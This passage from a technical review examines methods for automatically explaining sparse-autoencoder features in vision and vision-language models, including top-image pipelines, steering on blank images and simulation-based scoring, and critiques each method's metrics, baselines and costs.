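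They also edited the patches that covered an object in 100 photographs, either subtracting the direction of the object's feature or adding that of another object's feature. A language model then scored the new description of each image from 0 to 2. With DINOv2, removal averaged 1.43 and replacement 1.46. With a projector trained without the added term, the same edits scored only 0.22 and 0.06. This is better evidence for the labels than the matching rate, because a direction learned from text about dogs made the model describe a dog in place of a cat. However, removal often had side effects. In one photograph of a cat on a couch, subtracting "cat" produced a description of a person in a white shirt and a red scarf.

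The labels describe what reaches the language model through this projector, not the features of an SAE trained on DINOv2 itself. The added term also discourages the projector from passing on anything that the text SAE can't reconstruct. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that rare concepts may activate broader, less precise features. Purely visual properties, such as a corner that lines up with the patch grid, may have no matching feature.

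## Zhang et al. (2024): a multimodal model explains features from their top images

The usual automated method for explaining vision features is to have a multimodal model describe a feature's top-activating images, as GPT-4o did for Choi and Lim. This doesn't require a word list. Zhang, Shen and colleagues applied the method to a vision-language model in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024) and measured how well the descriptions fit.

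### From a dataset to a sentence

The method involves a subject model, whose features need explaining, and an explainer model, which writes the explanations. It has five steps:

1. Run a dataset of images through the subject model and the SAE, and record each feature's activation at every patch.
2. Pool each feature's patch activations into one score per image, usually by taking the mean.
3. Keep the k images with the highest scores. Five is a common choice.
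4. Mark where the feature is active, either by blacking out all other patches or by laying a heatmap over the image.
5. Give the marked images to the explainer and ask what the marked regions have in common.

Let $f_{i,j}(I)$ be the activation of feature i at patch j of image I, with P patches per image. Steps 2, 3 and 5 are then

$$S_i(I) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{j=1}^{P} f_{i,j}(I), \qquad \mathcal{T}_i = \text{the } k \text{ images with the highest } S_i, \qquad e_i \sim m_{exp}(e \mid \text{prompt}, \mathcal{T}_i)$$

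The last expression means that the explainer generates the explanation $e_i$ from the prompt and the marked images.

Researchers need to run the first step only once for the whole dictionary. Storing the results would be a problem with an ordinary SAE, but a TopK SAE leaves few values to store. Zhang and colleagues had 46,684 images, 576 patches per image and 131,072 features, or 3.5 trillion activations. At most 256 features are active on each patch, so they had to keep only about 7 billion.

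In step 4, black masks can hide context that the explainer needs, while heatmaps leave the surroundings visible, so the explainer may describe those instead of the highlighted area. Ferrando and colleagues tried both on Gemma 3's image encoder. Explanations from masked images matched the feature's active area slightly better, but explanations from heatmaps did better when the researchers generated images from the text and checked whether they activated the feature.

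### Explaining 5,000 features of LLaVA-NeXT

Zhang and colleagues studied the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT. They trained a TopK SAE on its 25th layer, with the roughly 779,000 samples of images and text used to fine-tune the model. Doubling the dictionary to 262,144 features did not lower the loss, so they kept 131,072.

The explainer was LLaVA-OneVision, a related model with 72 billion parameters. It received each feature's top five images with the inactive patches blacked out. It was prompted to give a short, direct description, or to answer "Unable to produce descriptions" if it found no meaningful pattern. A smaller language model then shortened the answers, for example from "The feature activates on the train tracks ..." to "Train tracks".

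Zhang et al. report results for 5,000 features, just under 4 percent of the dictionary. They acknowledge that their image collection was too small and not diverse enough, and that as a result they may have mistaken some features for inactive ones.

### An SAE inside the language model

A diagram in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 conference version shows the SAE between two layers of the language model, after the image encoder and the projector. Its features therefore reflect what the language model computes from an image, which may differ from what the image encoder represents.

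As a result, the same feature can respond to both images and text, probably more often in late layers. According to *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), image representations gradually become more like text representations and converge with them in the middle to later layers. In *Line of Sight* (2025), which also examines LLaVA-NeXT, human raters more often called features "multimodal" if they came from later layers.

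An explanation based only on images can miss part of what a feature represents. Zhang and colleagues found a feature that responds to chairs in pictures. When they set it to a high value and asked the model for a story, it wrote about a chairman. Another feature, for keys and keychains, produced a story about analytics software. Both features seem to represent a word with several meanings, and photographs show only one of those meanings.

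Zhang and colleagues also tested whether features for objects affect the output. They gave the model a white image, asked what it saw, and steered 100 such features one at a time. Only 11 changed the answer. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the steered answers at 6.36 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.02 for a random selection, so the explanations fit the effects fairly well where there were any. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other features may have suppressed the effects of the other 89. The question may also have failed to bring those effects out.

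Finding a particular feature was also difficult, because colours, shapes and patterns activate many features on almost every image. On a picture of a joyful scene, the feature for happiness was only the 78th strongest. To find features for emotions, Zhang and colleagues chose a suitable picture, skipped some of its strongest features, and ran the pipeline on 30 to 100 of the others.

### Two scores for an explanation

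Zhang and colleagues used two automatic scores. The overlap score starts by giving the shortened explanation to a segmentation model, which marks everything in the image that matches the text. If the explanation is right, the marked area should coincide with the patches where the feature is active. With $M_{seg}$ for the marked area and $M_{feat}$ for the active patches, the score is the intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the top k images:

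$$\text{IoU}_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{I \in \mathcal{T}_i} \frac{|M_{seg} \cap M_{feat}|}{|M_{seg} \cup M_{feat}|}$$

For example, suppose a feature with the explanation "dog" is active on four patches of a 4 × 4 patch image. The segmentation model marks six patches as dog, including three of the feature's four. The two areas share 3 patches and together cover 4 + 6 − 3 = 7, so the IoU is 3/7, about 0.43.

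If the dog is a terrier and the only animal in the picture, "terrier", "dog" and "animal" would all mark the same six patches. All three would score 0.43, so the overlap score doesn't show which is at the right level of generality. Correct explanations also score lower when a feature is active away from the patches that cause it, as with the feature that Kim, Han and Kwak identified as "three".

The CLIP score measures whether the explanation and the images have similar vectors in CLIP's shared space:

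$$\text{CLIP}_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{I \in \mathcal{T}_i} \cos\left(T(e_i), V(I)\right)$$

T and V are CLIP's text and image encoders. Ferrando and colleagues mask the inactive patches before encoding the images, so the score reflects the active region. Zhang and colleagues describe comparing the explanation with "the image" and don't mention a mask. If they used whole images, an explanation could score well by describing the picture as a whole rather than the part that activates the feature.

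### How well did the explanations fit?

The table gives results for six kinds of explanation, with CLIP scores multiplied by 100. For the random baseline, Zhang and colleagues replaced each feature's top images with five random ones. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o and people judged an explanation consistent with the active region.

| Kind of explanation | Overlap | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images | GPT-4o agrees | People agree |
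|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.20 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The overlap of 0.20 is forty times the 0.005 measured on random images, but this is a weak baseline because it would be close to zero for any explanation. If all features were active equally often, each would be active on about one of an image's 576 patches, so a segmented object could hardly overlap with it.

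A more informative baseline keeps the feature's top images and uses an unrelated explanation. Ferrando and colleagues did roughly this for 1,000 features of Gemma 3's encoder, using explanations generated from random directions. These scored 0.149 for overlap, compared with 0.206 for the standard pipeline. The CLIP scores, not multiplied by 100, were 0.179 and 0.190. So unrelated explanations received most of the typical score on both measures. Ferrando and colleagues used a different SAE and different images from Zhang and colleagues, so the numbers don't apply directly, but they suggest that both scores are better for comparing methods than for deciding whether a single explanation is right.

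Zhang and colleagues also computed both scores on the same five images that the explainer had used, so the scores don't show whether the explanations fit new images. Ferrando and colleagues scored explanations on separate images.

In the human check, two people judged each of 60 explanations, ten from each category. They agreed with the explanation in 75 percent of judgements, while GPT-4o agreed in 89 percent of its 600 cases. Ten explanations per category are too few to compare the categories, but the overall gap suggests that GPT-4o is a lenient judge. Neither check involved looking for images that match the explanation but leave the feature inactive. Zhang et al. also did not compare the explanations with ones written by people.

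In a smaller test with 100 features and different SAE settings, overlap was 0.30 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32. In the main experiment, overlap at layer 25 was 0.20, so changing the settings and the sample made about as much difference as changing the layer.

### The cost of explaining millions of features

The pipeline came from work on language models, where the top examples are pieces of text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated that explaining a million features would cost $200. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, received 40 text examples per feature, each 32 tokens long.

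Image features cost more. At the price Choi and Lim paid for GPT-4o's labels, a million would cost about $2,300.

Checking the explanations costs much more than writing them. In Paulo and colleagues' detection test, a model uses the explanation to predict which of 100 texts should activate the feature. With Llama as the judge, this would cost about $5,900 per million features, or 29 times as much as writing the explanations. Having the model simulate the activation at every token, as Bills and colleagues did for neurons, would cost at least $36,000.

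Explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more expensive model, scored only slightly better than Llama's, and both scored about as well as explanations written by a person. Paulo and colleagues note that they had not tuned their prompts for Claude.

### Adding text to the images

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, reused Zhang and colleagues' SAE and examined its first 5,000 features. They changed the pipeline to account for text as well as images. Their dataset pairs each image with a question and an answer, so they could select two sets of top five samples for each feature, one by its activation on image patches and the other by its activation on words. The explainer wrote a visual and a textual explanation where it could. For the visual explanation, it received the questions and answers along with the masked images.

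Zhang et al. called a feature multimodal if its two explanations had a cosine similarity above 0.8 when measured with both CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model. Otherwise, they kept whichever explanation fitted its own data better. This gave 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones, such as one that is active on both pictures of kayaking and the word "kayaking". The remaining 2,107 features, 42 percent of the total, got no explanation.

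Nearly four fifths of the explained features were therefore textual, which shows how much the SAE's position matters. Looking only at images would reveal little about most of this dictionary. The number of multimodal features is much less certain because it depends on the threshold, and would fall from 223 at 0.7 to 23 at 0.9.

Lanza and colleagues report that their visual explanations are up to 45 percent better than those from the image-only pipeline. They tested this by ranking all the explanations by similarity to each feature's images and checking whether the right one was among the top n. They blurred the inactive patches because black masks had made CLIP and ALIGN less reliable. Averaged over n from 1 to 5, the success rate rose from 24.6 to 65.8 percent with CLIP and from 22.0 to 67.0 percent with ALIGN. These are gains of 41 and 45 percentage points, although the paper describes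 the larger one as an improvement in cosine similarity.

The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the new method in two ways. The image-only pipeline produced 1,391 explanations, more than twice as many as the 602 visual and multimodal features in the new results. If the right explanation has to be picked out only from those produced by the same method, the larger set makes this harder. The new method may also have kept mainly the features that are easy to explain. Comparing the two methods on features that both explained would remove both advantages.

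The added text could also make an explanation fit the picture better without making it fit the feature better. Suppose a feature responds to rough water, but the questions under its top images are about kayaking. The explanation may be "kayaking", and a blurred kayak in the background would still raise the similarity. Lanza and colleagues instructed the explainer to give the text only marginal weight, but they didn't test whether it did.

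### How the images and the prompt shape the explanation

The pipeline can only explain a feature if the dataset contains what the feature responds to. Lanza and colleagues repeated their analysis of the first 1,000 features with images from another dataset, COCO. The number of visual features fell from 85 to 57, and the number of multimodal ones from 19 to 9. They also wanted to compare the wording of the explanations from the two datasets, but the table that should show the similarities repeats the feature counts instead.

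Paulo and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model's SAE with 131,000 features. On 10 million tokens from one collection of text, 15 percent of the features were never active, compared with 1 percent on another collection closer to the SAE's training data. Ferrando and colleagues found that explanations improved as they added images, but only slightly beyond about 15,000. They used ImageNet both to train the SAE and to explain its features, so a feature that is rare in the chosen images might need many more images.

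The top five images also show only a feature's strongest activations, which is why Gorton drew photographs from the whole range. Paulo and colleagues compared the two approaches on text. Explanations based only on the top examples were concise and reliably excluded texts that don't activate the feature, but they often failed to cover texts that activate it weakly. Explanations based on examples from the whole range covered more of these texts, but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

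Averaging over patches already puts features for small details at a disadvantage, and Zhang and colleagues add to this by instructing the explainer in their prompt to give up if "only a few scattered spots are highlighted". A feature for something like earrings could fail at either step, and the result would look the same as for a meaningless feature.

The wording of the prompt also affects the explanation. Zhang and colleagues asked the explainer to describe what was visible and avoid interpretation, whereas Ferrando and colleagues asked it to "favor a more general interpretation". The same five pictures could easily produce "people with raised arms" from the first prompt and "celebration" from the second. Differences between the explanations in different studies may therefore come from the prompts rather than the features.

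An explainer may also describe something that isn't there. Ferrando and colleagues gave three sizes of Gemma 3 a blank white image and asked for a description of the highlighted element. The two smaller models described a white space, but the largest described a stylised bird in flight. Ferrando and colleagues' prompt, unlike Zhang and colleagues', implies that an element is highlighted and gives the model no way to decline.

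Two studies of language models tried other ways of writing explanations. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free text with a structured language for describing patterns, because ordinary descriptions can be vague and inconsistent. The structured descriptions were as accurate as free text, and shorter and more consistent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) kept free text but had an agent propose several competing explanations and test them on prompts written for the purpose. This produced better explanations than a single attempt. A version for images would need pictures that distinguish between the competing explanations. For example, pictures of a poodle and a cat could help test whether a feature represents terriers, dogs or animals.

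## Ferrando et al. (2026): explaining a feature by steering a vision-language model

Explanations based on a feature's top-activating images can describe something that often appears in those images rather than what the feature represents. Ferrando and colleagues instead give a vision-language model a blank white image, switch on one feature inside its image encoder, and ask for a description. If the feature represents sand, the model should describe sand even though the image contains none.

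*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* had already shown that editing features in CLIP's image encoder changes what LLaVA writes, with no change to the language model. Ferrando and colleagues combined this idea with earlier work in which researchers asked text-only models to describe their own SAE features.

### Steering on a white image

Let $z_j$ be the encoder's activation vector at position j of one layer when the input is the white image, and let $d_i$ be the direction of feature i. The method adds a multiple of the direction at every position and lets the rest of the model run as usual:

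$$z'_j = z_j + \alpha\, d_i \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad e_i \sim m_{exp}(e \mid \text{prompt}, z')$$

The language model then generates the explanation $e_i$ from the prompt and the edited picture. The prompt says that the image highlights some element, which may be anything from a simple visual pattern to an abstract concept, and asks for a one-sentence description. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white ones.

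A small steering strength α may have no effect, while a large one may push the encoder into states that no real image produces. Ferrando and colleagues chose α on a validation set of 500 features, but they don't report its value or the score they used to choose it.

The method needs no image set because $d_i$ is a column of the decoder matrix, which is available as soon as training ends. It doesn't use the SAE's encoder either. However, the SAE was trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and scoring the explanations also requires images.

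Adding the direction at every position makes the feature fill the whole picture, which is natural for sand but not for an eye or a wheel. Ferrando and colleagues report that steering works particularly well for low-level features such as textures. This may partly be a side effect of steering every position, since the language model could well interpret an object's direction repeated at 4,096 positions as a pattern. Adding the direction to a small block of patches instead would test this.

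### Steering while showing the top images

The second method is a hybrid, which they call Steering-informed Top-k. The explainer receives the feature's top five images, with masks or heatmaps to mark the active patches, and the same edit amplifies the feature in all of them:

$$z'_j(I) = z_j(I) + \alpha\, d_i \;\text{ for every } j \text{ and every } I \in \mathcal{T}_i$$

The images provide realistic examples, and the edit is meant to focus the description on what the feature contributes to them. The hybrid uses the same prompt as the ordinary top-image method, so the prompt's wording can't cause any differences between their results.

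Ferrando and colleagues tested all three methods on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. Google kept Gemma 3's encoder frozen while training the language model, whereas InternVL3's developers trained both together. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on a middle layer of each encoder, with 8,192 features, 25 of them active per patch. They trained a third SAE on a layer three quarters of the way through Gemma 3's encoder. The explainer for each encoder was its own language model, which for Gemma 3 was the 27-billion-parameter version.

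### Scoring an explanation with generated images

Besides the overlap and CLIP scores, they used two scores that test an explanation on new pictures. They gave the explanation to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and ran the N resulting images through the encoder and the SAE. If $\mathcal{G}_i$ is the set of generated images and $S_i(I)$ is feature i's mean activation over the patches of image I, then

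$$\text{synthetic activation}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{I \in \mathcal{G}_i} S_i(I)$$

The other score, AUROC, compares the generated images with N random ImageNet photographs. It is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph does. Suppose three generated images activate a feature at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and three photographs activate it at 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The generated image has the higher activation in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5.

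These scores can reveal when an explanation is too broad, which the overlap score often can't. If someone explains a terrier feature as "animal", the generator will also draw fish and horses, which shouldn't activate the feature.

They are much worse at detecting an explanation that is too narrow or includes things the feature doesn't respond to. If a feature responds to dogs in general, pictures generated from "terrier" will activate it just as well as pictures generated from "dog". Pictures of "a bird on a branch" will activate a feature for branches, so including the bird lowers the explanation's score only a little.

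### The hybrid scores best, mostly on generated images

The table gives the results for the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder.

| Method | Marking of active patches | Overlap | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | none | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Top images | masks | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Top images | heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
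| Hybrid | masks | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Hybrid | heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |

Steering alone has a clearly lower AUROC than the top images. The hybrid scores higher than both, and raises synthetic activation by about 40 percent over the top images. Overlap and CLIP scores hardly differ between methods. With InternVL3, the methods rank in the same order by AUROC, with 0.655 for steering, 0.775 for top images with heatmaps and 0.833 for the hybrid.

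Ferrando and colleagues write that the hybrid performs best on every measure, across models and layers. Results in their appendix contradict this for the later layer of Gemma 3, where steering alone has the highest overlap, at 0.204, against 0.196 for the hybrid with masks. With heatmaps, the plain top images also score slightly higher than the hybrid on overlap and CLIP score. These differences are tiny, and the hybrid leads on the two generated-image scores in every comparison, so the overstatement matters little.

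Steering works better at the later layer. Its AUROC rises to 0.773, close to the 0.782 of top images with masks, possibly because fewer layers remain between the edit and the language model, so the direction arrives in a form closer to what the language model normally receives. But the AUROC of the top images also rises, by around 0.06, so some of the improvement probably comes from later features being easier to describe.

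### Do the explanations come from the feature?

A language model asked to describe a blank picture might make something up. Ferrando and colleagues therefore repeated the steering experiment for 1,000 Gemma 3 features with two controls. In one, they replaced each feature's direction with a random vector of the same length, and in the other, with the direction of a different, randomly chosen feature.

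Steering with the feature's own direction gave an AUROC of 0.691 and a synthetic activation of 0.353. AUROC fell to 0.439 with random vectors and 0.448 with the directions of other features, and synthetic activation fell to 0.008 in both cases. This is convincing evidence that the explanations depend on the particular feature. The control using other features is the more demanding one, because its explanations describe real features and would look sensible to a reader.

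Unrelated explanations keep most of the usual overlap score, but in this paper they kept only 2 percent of the synthetic activation. Generated images are therefore far better than the overlap score for distinguishing correct explanations from incorrect ones.

An uninformative explanation should get an AUROC of 0.5, but the controls scored lower. Perhaps ordinary photographs contain more objects than generated images, and so have more chances to activate a given feature. Whatever the reason, the artificial look of the generated images doesn't cause the high scores.

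Steering's average score of 0.675 may combine two quite different groups of features. Steering would reach that average if it explained about 60 percent of features as well as the hybrid does (0.838) and the rest no better than the controls (0.44). The true distribution is surely less tidy, but a split of this kind is plausible. Joseph and colleagues could push CLIP's output towards particular words with only 10 to 15 percent of its features. Their test used a fixed word list, which is a narrower output than free text.

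Larger language models produced better explanations. AUROC and synthetic activation both rose as Gemma 3 increased from 4 billion to 12 billion to 27 billion parameters, with everything else unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues expect the trend to continue, although three sizes from one model family are weak evidence for this. The largest version also described a nonexistent bird when given the unedited white image. If a direction has little effect, such an answer is harder to discard than a small model's description of a white space.

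When steering and the top images lead to similar explanations of a feature, the top-image explanation tends to score higher. Ferrando and colleagues measured the similarity with a sentence-embedding model and found this pattern on both encoders, except for Gemma 3's CLIP score. Agreement could therefore serve as a check that takes little compute and needs no image generator. The two explanations aren't fully independent evidence, though, because the same language model writes both and may repeat the same phrases in both. Common subjects such as dogs may also be easier to explain with either method, which would produce the correlation without one method confirming the other.

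### Contextual bias: how a branch becomes a bird

For one feature, the top images led to the explanation "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries", and the hybrid gave "Flowering tree branch". Ferrando and colleagues call the error in the first explanation contextual bias. The feature responds to the background, but birds appear in front of it so often that the explanation describes a bird.

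A white image contains no birds, so steering can't make this mistake in the same way, but it may make others. The other two explanations mention blossoms or flowers, not berries, so the language model may have added the berries because it associates them with branches.

To measure the bias, Ferrando et al. took the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap between steering and top images. Gemma 3 27B sorted the explanations into "background", "animal" and "other". They then counted the features for which steering gave an explanation about the background and another method gave one about an animal.

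| Encoder | Marking of active patches | Steering | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | masks | 0 | 23 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 | heatmaps | 0 | 125 | 116 |
| InternVL3 | masks | 0 | 19 | 13 |
| InternVL3 | heatmaps | 0 | 125 | 117 |

The paper gives 47.7 percent for the 125 Gemma 3 features with heatmaps. This is probably a typo for 41.7 percent, which is 125 out of 300. The other percentages all fit a total of 300, and the paper gives 41.7 percent for the same count on InternVL3.

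The zeros for steering follow from the definition of a background feature. Steering's own explanations determine which features count as background, so steering can't label a background feature as an animal. Nobody counted the reverse case, in which the top images suggest a background and steering suggests an animal. A fair comparison would need an independent way to establish what each feature responds to, such as testing it on pictures of a branch without a bird and a bird without a branch.

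The choice of features also favours steering. Selecting for a large gap in overlap picks out the features on which the methods disagree most, and the ones of interest here are those where steering scored high. The 125 features are 1.6 percent of Gemma 3's 7,690 live features. The bias could be more common than 1.6 percent, since the other features were not examined, but 41.7 percent is not an estimate for the whole dictionary.

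For Gemma 3, adding steering to heatmaps reduces the count from 125 to 116, while switching from heatmaps to masks without steering reduces it to 23. Ferrando and colleagues may have selected a separate 300 features for each kind of marking. Even if they did, animals account for far fewer of the worst cases when masks black out the surroundings. Someone who mainly wants to avoid contextual bias should probably start with masks.

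Yet heatmaps give the higher AUROC, both for the top images and for the hybrid. The weakness of the generated-image scores may explain this. When Stable Diffusion generates an image of a bird on a blossoming branch, the branch in the image activates the branch feature. The setup with the best AUROC on Gemma 3's middle layer, 0.838, also produced explanations that named an animal for 116 of the 300 selected features.

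### A map of about 5,000 features

Ferrando and colleagues then used the three methods together to describe the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder. For each feature, they ranked the three explanations on every score and kept the one with the best total rank. They kept the hybrid's explanation most often. Steering and top images were chosen about equally often, even though steering scores lower on average, so each seems to succeed on some features where the other fails.

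Ferrando et al. discarded a feature if its winning explanation had an overlap below 0.2 or a synthetic activation below 0.3. About 5,000 of the 7,690 live features passed. They converted the explanations of these features into vectors, grouped the vectors into 30 clusters, and had Gemma 3 27B name each cluster from 20 randomly chosen members. The names include "Human poses/figures", "Trees & Foliage", "Vehicles" and "Repeating patterns/textures". A reader can also search the vectors by meaning. The team used this search to find the perspective and depth features that they contrasted with Thasarathan and colleagues' claim about DINOv2.

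The 65 percent pass rate is not the share of features with a correct explanation. The same scores determined both the winning explanation for each feature and whether it passed, so some explanations will have passed by luck. The overlap threshold of 0.2 is not far above 0.149, the average for random vectors. The other threshold applies to raw activation, so it removes features that always activate weakly, even if their explanations fit well. A different set of features might also pass under other scores, since Chiaburu and colleagues found that established interpretability measures for vision SAEs don't correlate with one another.

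### What a direction does and what activates a feature

Steering shows how a feature's direction affects the rest of the model, but all four scores depend on what activates the feature: the patches where it is active, its top images, or its response to generated pictures. An explanation could describe a direction's effect perfectly and still score badly because the feature activates on something else. This may be part of why steering scores lower.

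How much a feature's response to images differs from its effect when steered probably depends on the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) measured both in a driving model. It edited scenes by turning a green light red or by adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded how each feature's activation changed. Separately, it increased the same features by steering and measured the change in braking. Even among the features that responded most to the edits, the signs of the two changes matched in only 61 percent of cases, where chance would give about 50, and the correlation was 0.172. The paper interprets this as consistent alignment, but with that correlation, one quantity accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the other.

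The effect of steering along a direction can also change with the steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the contemplative voice sometimes appeared at half the strength that removed the AI disclaimers entirely. An explanation written at a single strength could have missed it. Ferrando and colleagues could generate explanations at several values of α and keep those that stay the same.

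### What it costs

Such repetition is affordable because steering takes little computation per feature. The appendix estimates the cost of running a model with P parameters on T tokens as 2PT operations. For one feature, this gives

$$C_{steer} \approx 2P\,(T_{prompt} + T_{img} + T_{expl}), \qquad C_{top} \approx 2P\,(T_{prompt} + 5\,T_{img} + T_{expl})$$

For a model with 27 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens per image and about 150 tokens for the prompt and explanation, steering takes roughly 0.23 quadrillion operations per feature. The top-image method takes roughly 1.1 quadrillion, nearly five times as many, because it processes five images instead of one.

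The top-image method must also find the top images first. According to the appendix, this search dominates the total computation when the image set is large. The appendix's formula uses the parameter count of the whole vision-language model for every image, which gives 11 quintillion operations for 50,000 images, more than the 8.6 quintillion needed to write explanations for all 7,690 live features. But recording activations requires only the image encoder, which has 400 million parameters. With that parameter count, the search takes 0.16 quintillion operations, or about 2 percent of the computation for writing the explanations. It would need more computation than writing the explanations only with more than 2.6 million images.

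The hybrid uses as much compute as the top-image method and more than steering, so the claim that it improves explanations "without additional computational cost" is true only relative to the top-image method. These estimates exclude scoring, which requires the image generator to produce N images per explanation.

### Encoders without a language model

Steering works only if a language model can interpret the encoder's output. This holds for the SigLIP variant in Gemma 3, but DINOv2 and DINOv3 come with no language model. Kravets and colleagues attached one to DINOv2 by training a projector, but an explanation produced this way can describe only what the projector passes on.

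*From Activation to Intervention* explains a feature with pictures instead of text. It edits the activations of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 and reconstructs two images from them, one with the feature reduced and one with it increased. One feature is active on the pale tails of birds. Increasing it turned the tail bright white, which ruled out the bird's pose as the property the feature represents.

In the paper's main test, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, had to pick which of two similar photographs activates a feature more. For DINOv3 on a dataset of North American birds, it was right 62.8 percent of the time with a text description written from the top images, and 66.3 percent with the top images themselves. Adding images that barely activate the feature raised this to 73.0 percent, and adding the reconstructions raised it to 74.8. The reconstructions helped in seven of eight combinations of encoder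 and dataset, but never by more than 1.8 points, so they contributed less than the images that barely activate the feature. The edits are also imprecise. When the researchers ran the reconstructions back through the encoder, the edited patch feature moved in the intended direction in only 64.4 percent of cases.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest training a vision-language model to describe its own features, rather than relying on an ability it was not trained for. *SAEExplainer* (2026) already trains an explainer this way for text-only models, using activations to guide which explanations it learns to prefer.

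## Scoring explanations and features without a human reader

A model can write thousands of explanations in a day, but most are useless without a way to tell which to believe. Unrelated explanations still get most of the usual overlap and CLIP scores, and scores based on generated images seldom reveal that an explanation is too narrow. A stricter test is whether someone could predict where the feature is active from the explanation alone.

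### One model explains, another predicts

Bills and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 for neurons in a language model. One model, the explainer, reads pieces of text with the neuron's activation on every token, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes an explanation. A second model, the simulator, receives the explanation and more text without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a:

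$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2 \, \sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

This is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Doubling every prediction does not change the correlation.

Language models can read tokens of text, but a patch token from a vision model means nothing to them. In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the test to images by turning the images into text:

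1. Train an SAE on patch tokens.
2. Cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have the multimodal model LLaVA 1.5 describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square. Average the feature's activations over the patches in each square.
3. Find the ten images with the highest mean activation. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask what causes the high activations.
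4. Give the language model this explanation and the captions of ten other images, which are the remaining five top images and five random ones. It predicts an activation for each of the 160 squares.
5. Compute the correlation between the 160 predictions and the real activations.

A version of Google's Gemma served as both explainer and simulator.

One example from the study is feature 4762 of an SAE on DINOv2, tested on photographs of birds. Gemma's explanation was green vegetation, "specifically focusing on the textures, veins, and shapes of leaves, grass, and plants". It scored 0.76, which is high for the study. But the data given to Gemma included a square of blue and white sky with an activation of 6, equal to that of a leaf and higher than that of a lawn. The feature may well respond to whatever surrounds the bird.

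An incomplete explanation can score well because half the test images are random, and these are fairly easy to tell from the top images. Chiaburu and colleagues print the values for the first six and the last five squares, which presumably come from a top image and a random one.

| | First six squares | Last five squares |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 |
| Gemma's prediction | 9, 8, 4, 9, 9, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

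The correlation over these eleven squares is 0.94. It would have been 0.97 if Gemma had predicted 9 for all of the first six and 0 for all of the last five, without distinguishing between squares in the same image. A high score can therefore mean that the explanation fits the kind of picture but not the part of it that activates the feature. Computing the correlation separately within each top image would be a harder test.

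### What the captions leave out

Each square is 56 pixels wide, and LLaVA describes it without seeing its neighbours. This method would miss the feature that Kim, Han and Kwak identified as "three", because no single square contains three of anything. It would probably also miss Fry's feature for animals eating other animals. It can lose small details too, because it averages the activations of a dozen or more patches in each square.

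Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captioning discards visual information and that the most frequent words in Gemma's explanations are rather generic. They also say they can't tell how much of a low score comes from the SAE and how much from the captioner or the language model.

Scores depend on the language model. On the same 100 features of one SAE, the average score was 0.20 with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, 0.35 with the 12-billion version and 0.33 with the 26-billion version. A score of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and comparing SAEs makes sense only if the captioner, explainer and simulator stay the same. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that newer multimodal models could explain and predict directly from the images, without captions.

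### The shuffled captions and the user study

As a control, they shuffled the captions among the squares. The average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on the captions describing the right squares. This check is necessary but easy to pass, because shuffling across images also destroys the difference between top images and random ones, which the simulator could predict from any roughly suitable explanation. A harder control would give the simulator another feature's explanation, much as Ferrando and colleagues steered with another feature's direction.

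Chiaburu and colleagues also ran the test on people. For each of two features, 21 participants looked at five top images with the activations printed on the grid and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then predicted the activations for ten more images, using a scale of low, medium and high to keep the task manageable. It still took 25 minutes on average. The researchers excluded participants whose explanations were missing or very vague, which left 16.

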